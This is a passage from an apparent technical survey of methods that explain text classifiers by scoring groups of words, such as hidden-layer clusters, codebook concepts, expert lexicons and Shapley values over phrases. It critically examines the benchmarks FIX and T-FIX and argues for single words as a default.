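LACOAT draws the groups it shows from the training texts. It scores the words of the new text one by one, even if several belong to the same concept, so it indicates how the classifier represents an important word but not which words affect the decision together. A simple extension would be to give one score to all the words in the new text that share a concept.

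Yu and colleagues checked step 3 by holding back a tenth of the clustered vectors and testing whether the small classifier could put them back in the right cluster. For BERT on film reviews, it did so less and less often in the later layers:

| Layer | Right cluster ranked first | Right cluster in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 97% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 83% | 98% |
| 12 (last) | 68% | 94% |

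They attribute the decline to crowding, because the clusters lie closer together in later layers. But they base most of their explanations on the last layer, where nearly a third of the assignments were wrong. A neighbouring cluster may well point to the same label, but the reader will see different examples.

Later layers also sort words by label. In a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, one concept in the initial embedding layer mixed positive and negative comparatives and superlatives, as a cluster of static embeddings might. The corresponding concept in layer 6 contained negative adjectives and adverbs. In the last layer, 95% of RoBERTa's clusters had at least 90% of their members from reviews with the same label, compared with 78% of BERT's and 67% of Llama 2's. The change can be abrupt. In BERT, the highest-scoring token belonged to a cluster for the predicted label 32% of the time in layer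 9 and more than 99% in layer 10.

Sorting by label keeps "good" and "terrible" apart but makes the groups less informative. In the last layer of a sentiment classifier, the highest-scoring token is usually the classification token, so the concept is a collection of whole sentences from the training reviews. Explaining that BERT called a review negative because it resembles other negative reviews adds little to the label. The middle layers may be more useful, since some of their clusters still consist of words but already separate positive from negative.

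### Clustering the words of one text

T-EBAnO groups and scores the words of the text itself. Ventura, Greco and colleagues (2022), in *Trusting deep learning natural-language models via local and global explanations*, describe the procedure for BERT:

1. Add up each word's vectors from the last four layers and compress the result into fewer numbers.
2. Sort the words into K clusters by the same assign-and-average procedure as for static embeddings. Do this for every K from 2 to about √(n + 1), where n is the number of words.
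3. Delete each cluster in turn, run the classifier on the remaining words and calculate the cluster's influence.
4. Show the cluster with the highest value of 0.6 times its influence plus 0.4 times the share of words outside it. The second term favours small clusters.

The influence measure, called nPIR, combines the absolute and relative changes in the label's probability:

$$\mathrm{nPIR} = \frac{x}{1+|x|}, \qquad x = (p_o - p_f)\left(\frac{p_o}{p_f} + \frac{p_f}{p_o}\right)$$

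Here p<sub>o</sub> is the probability for the original text and p<sub>f</sub> is the probability after the deletion. The result lies between −1 and 1, and positive values mean that the cluster supported the label. A fall from 0.99 to 0.56 gives 0.5, the threshold above which Ventura and colleagues call a group highly influential. They included the ratios so that changes between small probabilities would count, but the formula gives them little weight. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 halves the probability but gives only 0.02.

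The clusters were compared with two other kinds of group, whole sentences and parts of speech (such as all the adjectives or all the verbs). One test text was "This film was very awful. I have never seen such a bad movie." Deleting the first sentence had an influence of 0, because the second makes the same point. Deleting the chosen cluster, "was", "awful", "bad" and "movie", which spans both sentences, had an influence of 0.98. Deleting just the two adjectives had slightly more influence, so in this example grouping by part of speech worked better than using the hidden layers.

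Over 400 film reviews, the clusters did much better. The table shows how often each method found at least one highly influential group, first with single groups and then with pairs of groups as well:

| Kind of group | Single groups | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 22% | 30% |
| Parts of speech | 33% | 70% |
| Hidden-layer clusters | 75% | 86% |

Part of this advantage comes from trying more groups. For a review of 326 words, T-EBAnO tries 170 clusters, compared with five part-of-speech groups. A second experiment controlled for this by testing at least five times as many random groups as clusters. Among groups with an influence of at least 0.9, three-quarters of the clusters covered less than 35% of the film review, while three-quarters of the random groups covered less than 55%. The hidden layers therefore help to find the words that matter, though a group that covers a third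 of a review is still a lot to read.

The clusters can also contain words that few people would pick as reasons for a label. BERT labelled one favourable review negative with a probability of 0.99, and deleting the two occurrences of "there" changed the label. A group that looks unhelpful can thus show that a prediction depends on very little evidence.

Ventura and colleagues compared T-EBAnO with LIME and SHAP by deleting the top fifth of the words in film reviews and measuring the average fall in the label's probability. The fall was 71% for T-EBAnO, 59% for SHAP and 48% for LIME. This test unfairly favours T-EBAnO, which chooses its group by deleting words and measuring the same effect. Its speed is a more solid advantage. It took an average of 38 seconds per review, against 304 for LIME and 484 for SHAP.

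### Codebooks in place of clusters

Hierarchical clustering compares every pair of vectors, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of vectors. Dalvi and colleagues needed about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 vectors. Two more recent methods instead learn a codebook, a list with a fixed number of vectors, often 400, that represent the concepts.

The first, by Garg and colleagues, connects two layers. Adjacent layers repeat much of the same information, so clusters from a single layer do not show what the network carries forward. The method tries to find out:

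1. Take each word's vector from a lower layer, such as layer 8 of RoBERTa, and adjust it slightly.
2. Replace it with the nearest vector in the codebook. During training, pick one of the five nearest at random, favouring the closest, so that more of the codebook comes into use.
3. Train a second network to reconstruct the vectors of a higher layer, such as layer 12, from the replacements.
4. Treat words with the same codebook vector as one concept.

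Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + 0.1\,\lVert z - e \rVert^2$$

where y is the real vector in the higher layer, ŷ is its reconstruction, z is the adjusted vector from the lower layer and e is the codebook vector that replaces it. The first term rewards concepts that help to predict what the network computes next, and the second keeps words close to their concepts. However, the second network also receives the lower-layer vectors directly. It can use them to fill in whatever the codebook lacks, so an accurate reconstruction does not prove that the concepts capture the network's computation.

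Garg and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, toxic comments and news articles, using BERT, RoBERTa, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. Depending on the dataset and model, the main concept of 28% to 76% of content words changed with the text's label, as it did for "entertainment".

Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, aimed mainly to reduce the time and memory needed. Their method, VQLC, uses only the last layer and reconstructs the same vectors it starts with. After training, it takes the average of the vectors assigned to each codebook entry as the concept. VQLC processed 500,000 vectors in about nine minutes with 2.5 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary k-means clustering took seven minutes but used 17.5 gigabytes. LACOAT took about three and a half hours for 100,000 vectors, used 229 gigabytes for 200,000 and failed on anything larger. The memory figures are not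 fully comparable, because LACOAT ran on ordinary processors and the others on graphics processors, but the differences are too large for that to matter much.

### Removing a concept

A cluster can exist in a hidden layer without affecting the decision. For example, a sentiment classifier might group actors' names separately from directors' names without using either group to predict sentiment. T-EBAnO checks for this by deleting the cluster's words from the text and running the classifier again. The other methods use concept ablation, which means removing a concept from the vector that represents the whole text and checking whether the prediction changes.

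LACOAT's version subtracts the average vector of the most important concept from the final vector of the classification token. With RoBERTa, this changed 44% of the labels on film reviews and 46% on toxic comments, while subtracting a random vector of the same length changed about 0.1%. When the classifier had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 9% and 0.6%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the relevant information in that task is spread over several concepts.

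The comparison with random vectors is a weak test, since a random direction among hundreds will rarely matter to the classifier. The subtraction may also remove too much. In the sentiment classifier, the concept is usually an average of classification tokens very similar to the one being tested, so subtracting it may leave almost nothing. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 96% to 56%, close to the roughly 50% it would get by giving every review the same label.

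The codebook studies remove only the part of the text's vector h that points in the direction of the concept v:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v$$

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), removing v from h leaves (0, 4). Garg and colleagues applied this removal to an intermediate layer and measured its effect on a small separate network they had trained to predict the label from the text's vector. For RoBERTa on film reviews, removing their concepts lowered accuracy from about 88% to 6%, while removing those found by clustering lowered it to 63%. Guessing would give 50%, so removing their concepts switched most predictions to the other label instead of only erasing the evidence. This was their most favourable case. Across the 12 combinations of dataset and model, their method had the largest effect in five and clustering in three.

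In a more demanding control, they also removed a different concept from the same codebook. Removing the concept they had identified for the text had the larger effect in eight of nine combinations. This is better evidence than the comparison with random vectors because it suggests that the effect depends on which learned concept is removed. But the small network is not the model's own final step and may use information that the model ignores.

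The 2026 study measured the change in the model's own confidence. The table gives the average change after removing the concept that each method assigned to the text:

| Texts and model | VQLC | K-means | LACOAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | 0.493 | 0.499 | 0.484 |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | 0.466 | 0.483 | 0.481 |
| News, RoBERTa | 0.726 | 0.718 | 0.722 |
| Film reviews, Llama 2 | 0.060 | 0.023 | 0.041 |
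| Toxic comments, Llama 2 | 0.123 | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| News, Llama 2 | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.026 |

The RoBERTa results hardly differ between methods, probably because each removal destroys most of the vector. If a removal reduced a confident prediction to a guess, the model's confidence would fall by about 0.5 with two labels and about 0.75 with the four news labels, and the drops were close to this for all three methods. The Llama 2 results differ more between methods, and VQLC does best, but the effects are small. This may be because Llama 2 was prompted rather than trained on these tasks, so removing a single concept may affect its predictions less. VQLC's clearest advantage is therefore that it needs less computation.

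Yu and colleagues also compared VQLC with sparse autoencoders, which describe each vector as a combination of a few learned features. On film reviews, removing a VQLC concept changed a newer Qwen model's confidence by 0.30, while removing a concept made of words with the same strongest feature changed it by 0.06. On toxic comments, switching off the five strongest features directly had slightly more effect (0.33) than removing a VQLC concept (0.30).

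All these ablations change a vector inside the network. They can show that a concept matters for a prediction, but not how much the concept's words in the text contributed together, which only T-EBAnO measures.

### Naming a concept

Even if a cluster affects the decision, its name may be the annotator's invention, because people can find something in common among almost any set of words. In the BERT study, agreement on whether a cluster was meaningful was good but imperfect, at 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even perfect agreement would not show that the network uses the property people noticed. For example, one cluster contained "housekeeper", "Maid", "Mothers" and "Granny". Dalvi and colleagues describe it as a cluster of female roles, but "household" would also fit these words.

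Language models are even more likely to find a connection. When Yu and colleagues gave ChatGPT the predicted label, it explained how the text, the concept and the label were related even if the label was wrong, so they withheld the label. Four annotators then rated explanations of 50 predictions and found the concept helpful in 44 cases and the written summary helpful in 17. When the prediction was wrong, ChatGPT mostly wrote in the summary that there was no relationship.

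One way to avoid invented names is to show only the words. Garg and colleagues gave 14 people word clouds of the concepts for 19 film review sentences, without the sentences or their labels, and asked them to guess the model's prediction. They were right 78% of the time with the codebook concepts and 54% of the time with clusters, which is barely better than guessing. The model's predictions were wrong for about half of the sentences, so knowing the correct label would not have helped much. The result supports using the codebook concepts as a guide to the predicted label, but people could also guess correctly from a cloud of praise words that had nothing else in common.

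Ablation cannot show whether a cluster's name is accurate, because removing the cluster has the same effect whatever its name. To check a name, researchers could give people the name alone and ask them to pick out new word occurrences that belong to the cluster. If people could not do this, the name would describe the annotator's impression of the words better than it described the cluster.

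## Groups chosen by experts and users

Experts and users can choose groups that already have names. Psychologists who study politeness sort expressions into apologies, thanks and greetings, and bank analysts separate credit risk from legal risk. If an explanation scores these categories, its readers know what each score refers to. A cluster from a hidden layer has to be named before anyone can interpret it, and the name may be wrong.

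### The case for letting readers choose

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) concluded in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that a score is only as clear as the unit it describes. They had built prediction tools for specialists in five fields with no background in machine learning. One tool used more than 400 features to give social workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report of possible child abuse. Most of the confusion and distrust came from the features, rather than from the model or the type of explanation. People had selected the features by hand and worded them in ordinary English, but the social workers still had to work out what "role of child is sibling is FALSE" meant.

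Different professions also wanted units of different sizes. In online education, a broad category such as "participation" was more useful than separate counts of clicks and exercises. Security analysts found the original log entries more useful than summaries such as the number of failed requests, because they had to investigate particular web addresses. A method that takes its groups from grammar, a corpus or the classifier gives both kinds of reader the same units.

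Zytek and colleagues worked mainly with tables and set text aside as a separate problem. In *The FIX Benchmark*, Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024) extend the argument to text. They object that a single word is often too small to mean much relative to the whole document, and that the important units depend on the reader.

For some subjects, suitable groups already exist in a lexicon, a list that assigns words to categories. *Studying Politeness across Cultures Using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* (2020) presents one called PoliteLex. Its "apologetic" category includes "sorry", "my bad" and "my fault". It also has separate categories for "please" anywhere and "please" at the start of a sentence, a distinction that clusters of static embeddings cannot make. An explanation of a politeness classifier could give all the apologetic words in a message a single score labelled "apologetic".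 Praise and abuse belong to different categories, so their effects would not cancel out as they can in a cluster of words that appear in similar contexts.

Lexicons have practical drawbacks. When a word belongs to several categories, the groups overlap and the explanation needs a rule for dividing the credit between them. Lexicons also take expert work to build, which *TyDiP* (2022), a study of politeness in nine languages, considers infeasible for languages with few qualified researchers. It instead generated its lexicons automatically from an English one, and covered only 15 of the 20 English politeness strategies because the others required a parser.

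A more serious problem is that the classifier may rely on words other than those experts think should matter. LIME exposed the faulty newsgroup classifier because it scored "Posting" and "Host" individually, and a scholar of religion would not have created a category for them. In a similar example from Jin and colleagues, a classifier may learn to treat "puppy" as a sign of joy if the word is common in joyful comments, although people also write angry comments about puppies. An explanation limited to emotional categories would leave out "puppy" and hide the mistake. Any explanation that uses expert groups therefore also needs to score the words outside those groups.

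### InterpretCC

Another way to make a classifier's reasoning fit the user's categories is to build a new classifier around them. Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2024), in *InterpretCC*, give each group of words its own small network, which sees no other words. A gate, which is a separate network, reads the whole text and decides how much each of the small networks counts:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} G(x)_i \, f_i\big(M_i(x)\big)$$

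Here x is the text, K is the number of groups, M<sub>i</sub>(x) is the text with only group i's words kept, f<sub>i</sub> is that group's sub-network, and G(x)<sub>i</sub> is the weight the gate gives the group. A group with zero weight adds nothing to the sum.

For text, Swamy and colleagues took their groups from the Dewey Decimal Classification, which libraries use to arrange books under ten main subject headings. The procedure is as follows:

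1. Turn the subtopics under each heading into embeddings with SentenceBERT, a network designed to place texts with similar meanings close together.
2. Do the same for each word of the text, and send the word to the heading with the closest subtopic. "School" is closest to education, so it goes to Social Sciences.
3. Let the gate weight the ten headings. Set any weight below a threshold to zero.
4. Run the remaining sub-networks, each a version of DistilBERT (a smaller BERT), on their own words and add up the weighted outputs.

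During training, every heading keeps some weight so that all ten sub-networks can learn. The threshold applies only when the finished classifier makes a prediction.

The reader sees the active headings, their weights and the words under each. In an article about a meteor shower, "stars", "meteor" and "SPACE" fell under the heading Pure Science, which had half of the total weight. The classifier correctly chose the "Sci/Tech" label.

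The table compares InterpretCC with an ordinary DistilBERT on AG News and on short fragments from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. It gives the average accuracy over three training runs, with the standard deviation:

| Classifier | AG News | Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 89.93% ± 3.32 | 91.12% ± 2.03 |
| InterpretCC with Dewey headings | 90.35% ± 1.07 | 91.75% ± 1.86 |
| InterpretCC, always using two headings | 87.25% ± 2.48 | 92.98% ± 0.88 |
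| InterpretCC with single words | 85.72% ± 5.31 | 88.21% ± 3.41 |

With Dewey headings, the gains over DistilBERT are 0.42 and 0.63 points, much less than the variation between runs, so the groups had no measurable effect on accuracy. The version that selects single words did worse on average, but its results also varied too much for a firm conclusion. DistilBERT was also not a demanding baseline on AG News, since Gao and colleagues' readable rules scored about five points higher. Swamy and colleagues trained on 36,000 articles, which may explain some of that gap.

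The gate takes every word as input, so a word in an unselected category can still change the prediction by changing which categories the gate selects. Their claim that the design guarantees a faithful explanation, because a prediction depends only on the selected categories, is therefore not quite true. The explanation also does not show how the sub-networks, which are ordinary neural networks, use the words they receive.

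Splitting the text by subject can also separate the words of a phrase. SentenceBERT encodes each word separately, so "not" and "bad" may well be assigned to different subjects. No sub-network would then receive both words, and only the gate could respond to the combination. Most of the other grouping methods were meant to keep such words together.

The headings can mislead readers. On AG News, the gate activated "Language" 18,335 times, far more often than most other headings, though few news stories are about language. Swamy and colleagues suspect that this heading collects words with no close match among the library subjects. If they are right, its name would lead readers to think that the classifier had reacted to something linguistic. Setting a minimum similarity in step 2 and putting words that fall short in a group called "other" would describe these words more accurately. An article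 correctly labelled "Business" had high weights for Technology and Arts, and "Language" was also active. Dewey puts business management under Technology, so a librarian might understand part of this explanation, but most readers would not.

The researchers chose the Dewey headings because they are standardized and familiar. The headings are better suited to sorting news by subject than to judging films, because a word like "superb" expresses an opinion rather than naming a subject. The text experiments therefore test groups chosen by the researchers, which may be quite different from the groups that readers of film reviews or news would choose.

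The choice of groups can greatly affect accuracy. Swamy and colleagues also predicted whether students would pass online courses, using records of their activity instead of text. On one course, accuracy (with passes and failures counted equally) was 70% with groups taken from individual research papers, 82% with groups from a theory of learning habits and 81% with groups proposed by GPT-4. They accept that a poor choice of groups can lower accuracy, but argue that in applied work an accurate prediction with a useless explanation is not worth having. This is easier to accept when a tutor is deciding which students to help than when a doctor is making a diagnosis. InterpretCC also cannot explain a classifier already in use.

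### Financial expertise and Shapley values

In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) leave the model unchanged and use financial knowledge to choose the units of text. They calculate Shapley values by replacing phrases with neutral wording instead of deleting them, which keeps the text closer to ordinary English.

In one example, FinBERT, a sentiment classifier for financial text, scores a sentence saying that a company reported strong earnings for the quarter. On a scale from −1 to 1, the sentence gets 0.94 and a neutral version gets −0.04. Of the 0.98 difference, "strong" contributes 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" −0.02. When "stable" replaces "strong", the sentence still gets 0.87, but "stable" contributes only 0.57 and "earnings" contributes 0.34. Chen and Guo attribute this to "stable" being vague until the reader knows what is stable. A financial expert might therefore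 score "stable earnings" as one unit but leave "strong" on its own.

Familiar phrases can also make an error easier to diagnose. A general-purpose classifier read a description of a hedge fund that trades with the help of AI, and gave technology a probability of 64% and finance only 14%. Chen and Guo scored three phrases that an analyst would recognise:

| Phrase | Effect on "technology" | Effect on "finance" |
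|---|---|---|
| quantitative investment management | −0.09 | +0.11 |
| artificial intelligence and machine learning | +0.50 | −0.20 |
| trading strategies | +0.02 | +0.06 |

The two financial phrases hardly affected the result, which suggests that the classifier had not learned enough financial vocabulary. This would have been harder to infer from separate scores for "quantitative", "investment" and "management".

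Chen and Guo also turn financial expectations into axioms. One requires that a phrase not get a negative score if replacing it with neutral wording would never raise the output, whatever the context. Another requires a phrase with a consistently stronger effect to score at least as high as a weaker one. They prove that their version of the Shapley value satisfies these axioms. However, the axioms cover few real cases because they require consistent effects in every context. The first applies to "strong", for example, only if the word never lowers the output, even after "not". The axioms also don't determine which words to group, so the analyst must choose the groups as well as the neutral wording.

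Chen and Guo's largest experiment used the annual reports that US companies file with the financial regulator. Each report has a section on risks, which the company organizes under headings such as "Credit Risks". They treated everything under a heading as one group, asked ChatGPT-5.2 to rate the company's risk from 0 to 10, and divided the rating among the headings. The risk section averages more than 13 pages but has only about five headings, few enough to compute Shapley values exactly.

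ChatGPT-5.2 rated Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 report 10, with credit risks contributing 4.04 and market and liquidity risks 2.75. The bank collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its investments and depositors withdrew their money. Chen and Guo take the scores as a sign that the method found the right risks. But ChatGPT-5.2 was released long after the collapse and may have been trained on text about it. It also rated Wells Fargo 10 for 2024, so the total did not distinguish a bank about to fail from one that wasn't.

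The two banks used different headings, so Chen and Guo sorted their risks again under a shared set:

| Shared heading | Silicon Valley Bank, 2022 | Wells Fargo, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 4.10 | 3.18 |
| Market, interest rate and liquidity | 2.96 | 2.40 |
| Regulatory and legal | 1.10 | 2.04 |
| Operational and technology | 0.99 | 1.56 |
| Strategic and external | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Other | 0.21 | 0.12 |

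Wells Fargo's higher regulatory score fits its history, since regulators restricted its growth after a scandal over fake accounts. But its score for credit risk also rose, from 2.16 under its own headings to 3.18 under the shared ones, mainly because some of the mortgage material moved into the credit group. Credit risk went from just behind market risk to clearly first, although the bank's risks were the same. Both scores are correct for the words they cover. A company that writes its own headings could presumably make a large risk look smaller by splitting it among several headings, so shared headings are safer for comparisons.

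Headings can also help explain a change over time. Chen and Guo used the shoe company Crocs' 2020 text as the neutral version and measured how each heading changed the rating in 2021. Financial and accounting risks added 2.80 to the rating after the company borrowed to buy another brand, while risks from the wider economy lowered it by 0.70 as the pandemic eased. Chen and Guo did not compare their headings with other groups, so these examples show that expert groups can be informative, but not that they are better than words or automatic groups.

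### Measuring agreement with experts

Marking the right groups by hand in every text would be expensive. The FIX benchmark therefore tests whether automatic methods find groups that experts would recognise. It has six tasks across cosmology, medicine and psychology, and two of the tasks use text. The politeness task has 22,800 messages between Wikipedia editors in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, rated from very rude to very polite. The emotion task has 58,000 Reddit comments, labelled using 27 emotion categories and a neutral category.

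For each task, experts helped to design a formula A(g, x) that rates a group g in text x between 0 and 1. FIXScore then averages the ratings over the words:

$$\mathrm{FIXScore}(G, x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{1}{|G[i]|}\sum_{g \in G[i]} A(g, x)$$

Here G is the set of groups, d is the number of words and G[i] is the set of groups that contain word i. A word in several groups gets their average rating, and a word in none gets 0. This lowers the score of a method that picks out one good group and ignores the rest of the text.

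For politeness, Jin and colleagues started from lexicon categories such as gratitude and apologizing. They averaged the embeddings of each category's words to get a central point c. A group's rating is its average similarity to the category that suits it best:

$$A(g, x) = \max_{c}\ \frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{w \in g} \cos(e_w, c)$$

The embedding of word w is e<sub>w</sub>, and cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The results for both text tasks were as follows:

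| Groups | Politeness | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0.6851 | 0.1182 |
| Archipelago | 0.6773 | 0.0527 |
| BERTopic clusters | 0.6680 | 0.0912 |
| Random groups | 0.6478 | 0.0303 |
| Phrases, split at punctuation | 0.6351 | 0.0198 |
| Sentences | 0.6109 | 0.0120 |
| Whole text as one group | 0.6070 | 0.0103 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that individual words appear to match expert knowledge best. This would count against their paper's opening claim that single words are too small to interpret, but for politeness, the formula determines in advance which option scores best.

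### Why single words cannot lose

Suppose a message contains "sorry" and "thanks", with these invented similarities to two categories:

| | Apologizing | Gratitude |
|---|---|---|
| sorry | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| thanks | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Average of the two | 0.70 | 0.65 |

If the words are separate units, each word gets the score for its best category, and the FIXScore is (0.90 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.85. If they form one group, they have to share a category, and the better choice, apologizing, gives 0.70.

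The same happens with any partition. Each word belongs to exactly one group, so a group of n words contributes n times its rating to the total, and the division by |g| cancels out. What remains is a comparison between choosing one category for the whole group and choosing one for each word:

$$\max_{c}\sum_{w \in g}\cos(e_w, c)\ \le\ \sum_{w \in g}\max_{c}\cos(e_w, c)$$

The two sides can be equal only if one category is the best for every word in the group. Even if an expert put all the apologies in one group and all the thanks in another, those groups could therefore at best score the same as single words. This measure can't reward the expert for grouping the words correctly, as a measure of expert grouping should.

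The inequality also explains the order of several other results. Merging two groups can never raise the score, so phrases cannot score higher than single words, sentences made up of those phrases cannot score higher than the phrases, and the whole text must come last among the four. The formula does not determine how much the score falls. Archipelago scored only 0.008 lower than single words, either because it mostly joined words from the same category or because it left most words on their own. Random groups scored higher than phrases, but they probably contained fewer words, since the benchmark allowed up to 40 groups per message. The scores also cover a narrow range, with even the whole text as one group getting 0.61, so a score near 0.68 is less impressive than it looks.

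The result does not hold for overlapping groups, because a word can then count more than once. Suppose "sorry" has a similarity of 0.90 to apologizing, "spellchecker" has 0.30, and neither fits another category better. As separate groups, they average 0.60. If one group instead contains only "sorry" and another contains both words, the pair is rated 0.60. "Spellchecker" then gets 0.60, and "sorry" gets the average of 0.90 and 0.60, which is 0.75. The FIXScore rises to 0.675 because an irrelevant word gets a higher score from being grouped with a relevant one. An expert would hardly want groups chosen this way.

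FIX already contains a formula without this fault. For medical images with marked regions, it scores a group by its overlap with the best-matching region, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The same formula would reward correct grouping in text. If an expert marked the four words "please accept my apology" as one unit, each word alone would score 0.25 and the complete phrase would score 1. However, experts would have to mark the texts first. The formula can also give odd results. On images of gallbladder surgery, treating the whole image as one group scored 0.46, higher than every real method.

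### The emotion score

The emotion task uses a psychological model that arranges emotions around a circle. Its two axes are valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to intense. Jin and colleagues define the ends of each axis with the embeddings of sentences such as "I feel happy", then place every word of a comment on the resulting plane. One of their examples of a good group is "dangerous" and "die", from a comment about a dangerous stunt.

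Two distances determine the rating. The signal S is the average distance of the group's words from the circle, so words with a clear emotional meaning should have a low value. The relatedness R is the average distance between the words, which is low if they express similar emotions. The appendix combines them as

$$A(g, x) = \tanh\!\big(e^{-S(g)\,R(g)}\big)$$

A single word is at distance 0 from itself, so R is 0 and the rating is tanh(1), or about 0.76. Neither distance can be negative, so under this formula single words would again be unbeatable, this time even by overlapping groups. Two words that are each 0.5 from the circle and 1 apart get 0.65.

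But the printed formula would give 0.76 for every comment, while the published score for single words is 0.1182. The published emotion scores must therefore come from a different calculation, and the printed formula cannot explain their order.

The printed formula also wrongly gives "the" the same rating as "furious" when each stands alone. It gives the highest rating to the pair "delighted" and "miserable" if both lie exactly on the circle, because S is then 0 and the distance between the words no longer matters. Adding the two distances instead of multiplying them would fix both problems. Until someone reconciles the formula with the scores, the emotion results are weak evidence for or against any kind of group.

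### T-FIX

Many explanations now consist of sentences written by a language model instead of scored words. Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025), in *T-FIX*, adapt the benchmark to such explanations. Their experts draw up a list of criteria for each of seven tasks, including politeness and emotion, and another language model then checks each explanation:

1. Divide the explanation into separate claims, and merge claims that repeat each other.
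2. Discard claims that have no basis in the input or do not help to explain the prediction. About 77% of claims pass.
3. For each expert criterion, collect the claims related to it. Rate the match as complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0).
4. Give each claim the highest rating among its criteria, and average over all the claims, counting discarded ones as 0.

An explanation with four claims would score (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.625 if two claims fully met a criterion, one partly met another criterion and one was invented.

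Unlike the politeness formula in FIX, step 3 can give a group credit that its parts would not get separately. For example, claims about a high temperature and a fast heart rate may together meet a criterion for sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) that neither claim meets alone. The criteria can also be replaced, so experts who disagree can each use their own list.

In January 2026, Havaldar and colleagues tested six language models on 100 examples per task. When they simply requested an answer and an explanation, the explanations scored between 0.83 and 0.89 for politeness and between 0.87 and 0.92 for emotion. All of these scores fell when they told the models to question themselves before answering, with GPT-5.2's emotion score falling from 0.91 to 0.73. The medical tasks were harder, and explanations for sepsis scored between 0.36 and 0.56 with the simple request.

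The high scores on the text tasks may partly reflect agreement between language models. A model wrote the first draft of the criteria, the experts left about 90% of it unchanged, and another model did the scoring. In interviews, the experts largely agreed with the ratings, but only two of the ten were psychologists.

T-FIX also checks only the claims in an explanation. An explanation can contain reasons that a psychologist would approve of even if the model reached its answer in another way. Across the six models, Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent link between how well the explanations matched the experts' criteria and how often the answers were right.

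## The case for single words

Grouping words adds a choice that is not part of the classifier. Even methods that search for interactions or cluster hidden layers need someone to set a threshold or a number of groups. A sceptic would say this choice can change the explanation while the classifier stays the same.

Other arguments for single words are that words with opposite effects can cancel out inside a group, and that leave-one-out and LIME do well in some tests. The FIX benchmark also favours single words, but for politeness its formula guarantees that result. The dependence on the grouping is a more basic problem, because it arises even when every calculation is correct.

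### How merging two words changes a third

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a text contains "not", "very" and "good", and 0 otherwise. The three words have the same role in the decision. Whatever order they are added in, the output rises from 0 to 1 when the last word is added. Each word comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

Merging "very good" into one unit leaves two units and two possible orders, so "not" and the phrase each score 1/2. The merger raises the score of "not" from 1/3 to 1/2 and lowers the combined score of "very" and "good" from 2/3 to 1/2. Merging "not very" instead would raise "good" to 1/2. A designer can therefore make any one of three equally important words look as important as the other two together.

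LIME has the same problem. If its fit gives equal weight to every version of the text, "not" scores 1/4 when the words are separate and 1/2 when "very good" is merged. Leave-one-out doesn't have this problem, because deleting "not" lowers the output by 1 however the other words are grouped. The problem affects methods that average over many incomplete texts, since the grouping determines which incomplete texts they use.

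For a phrase's Shapley value to differ from the sum of its words' values, there must also be an interaction between at least three words. When only two words interact, each gets half of the interaction, and merging them adds the halves. That is why "not bad" scored 1.5 both as a phrase and as the sum of its words.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) gives some idea of how much interactions beyond pairs matter. Brom ran text classifiers on every combination of up to eight words or short spans from each request. A formula with only single words or spans and pairs of them explained 86% to 93% of the variance in the log-odds for the median request. But the same kind of formula explains 86% of the variance for the "not very good" classifier, so this result doesn't rule out changes as large as the one above.

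Even when everyone agrees on a group, there is more than one way to score it. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) gives formulas for two group scores, which can be compared with simply adding up the words:

| Score for "very good" | Value |
|---|---|
| Sum of the two words' Shapley values | 2/3 |
| Merge Shapley value | 1/2 |
| Union Shapley value | 1/3 |

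The Merge value treats the phrase as one of two units. The Union value divides the joint effect into three shares, one for each word involved, but gives a group only one share even if several of its words are involved. All three calculations are correct, so an explanation needs to state which one it uses.

### Room to pick a flattering partition

Three words can be partitioned into groups in five ways, and ten words in 115,975. If each group must be a span of consecutive words, ten words can still be partitioned in 512 ways, enough for a researcher to try many and publish the most flattering one.

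*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) merged categories of race in tabular data, for example into white people and everyone else. The average SHAP score for race fell in every such setting, and with that split, race was the most important factor for far fewer people. The researchers retrained the classifier after each merger, so some of the change may be real, but someone who wanted to hide a classifier's reliance on race could merge categories this way. Chen and Guo's bank example, where new headings moved credit risk into first place, involved no retraining.

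A fixed rule, such as always using a parser's phrases, stops people from choosing a partition for each text. But they still have to choose the rule, and may do so for practical reasons. In *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, Zhang (2025) divides a whole text's score among tokens, constituents or sentences, depending on the text's length. Zhang calls the choice a hyperparameter (a setting the researcher picks) and describes it as a trade-off between detail and the amount of computation.

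Single words are a sensible default because readers know how text divides into words, and nobody adjusts that division to suit a particular text. The default is not neutral, though, because words are also a convention, and software has to merge tokens to get them.

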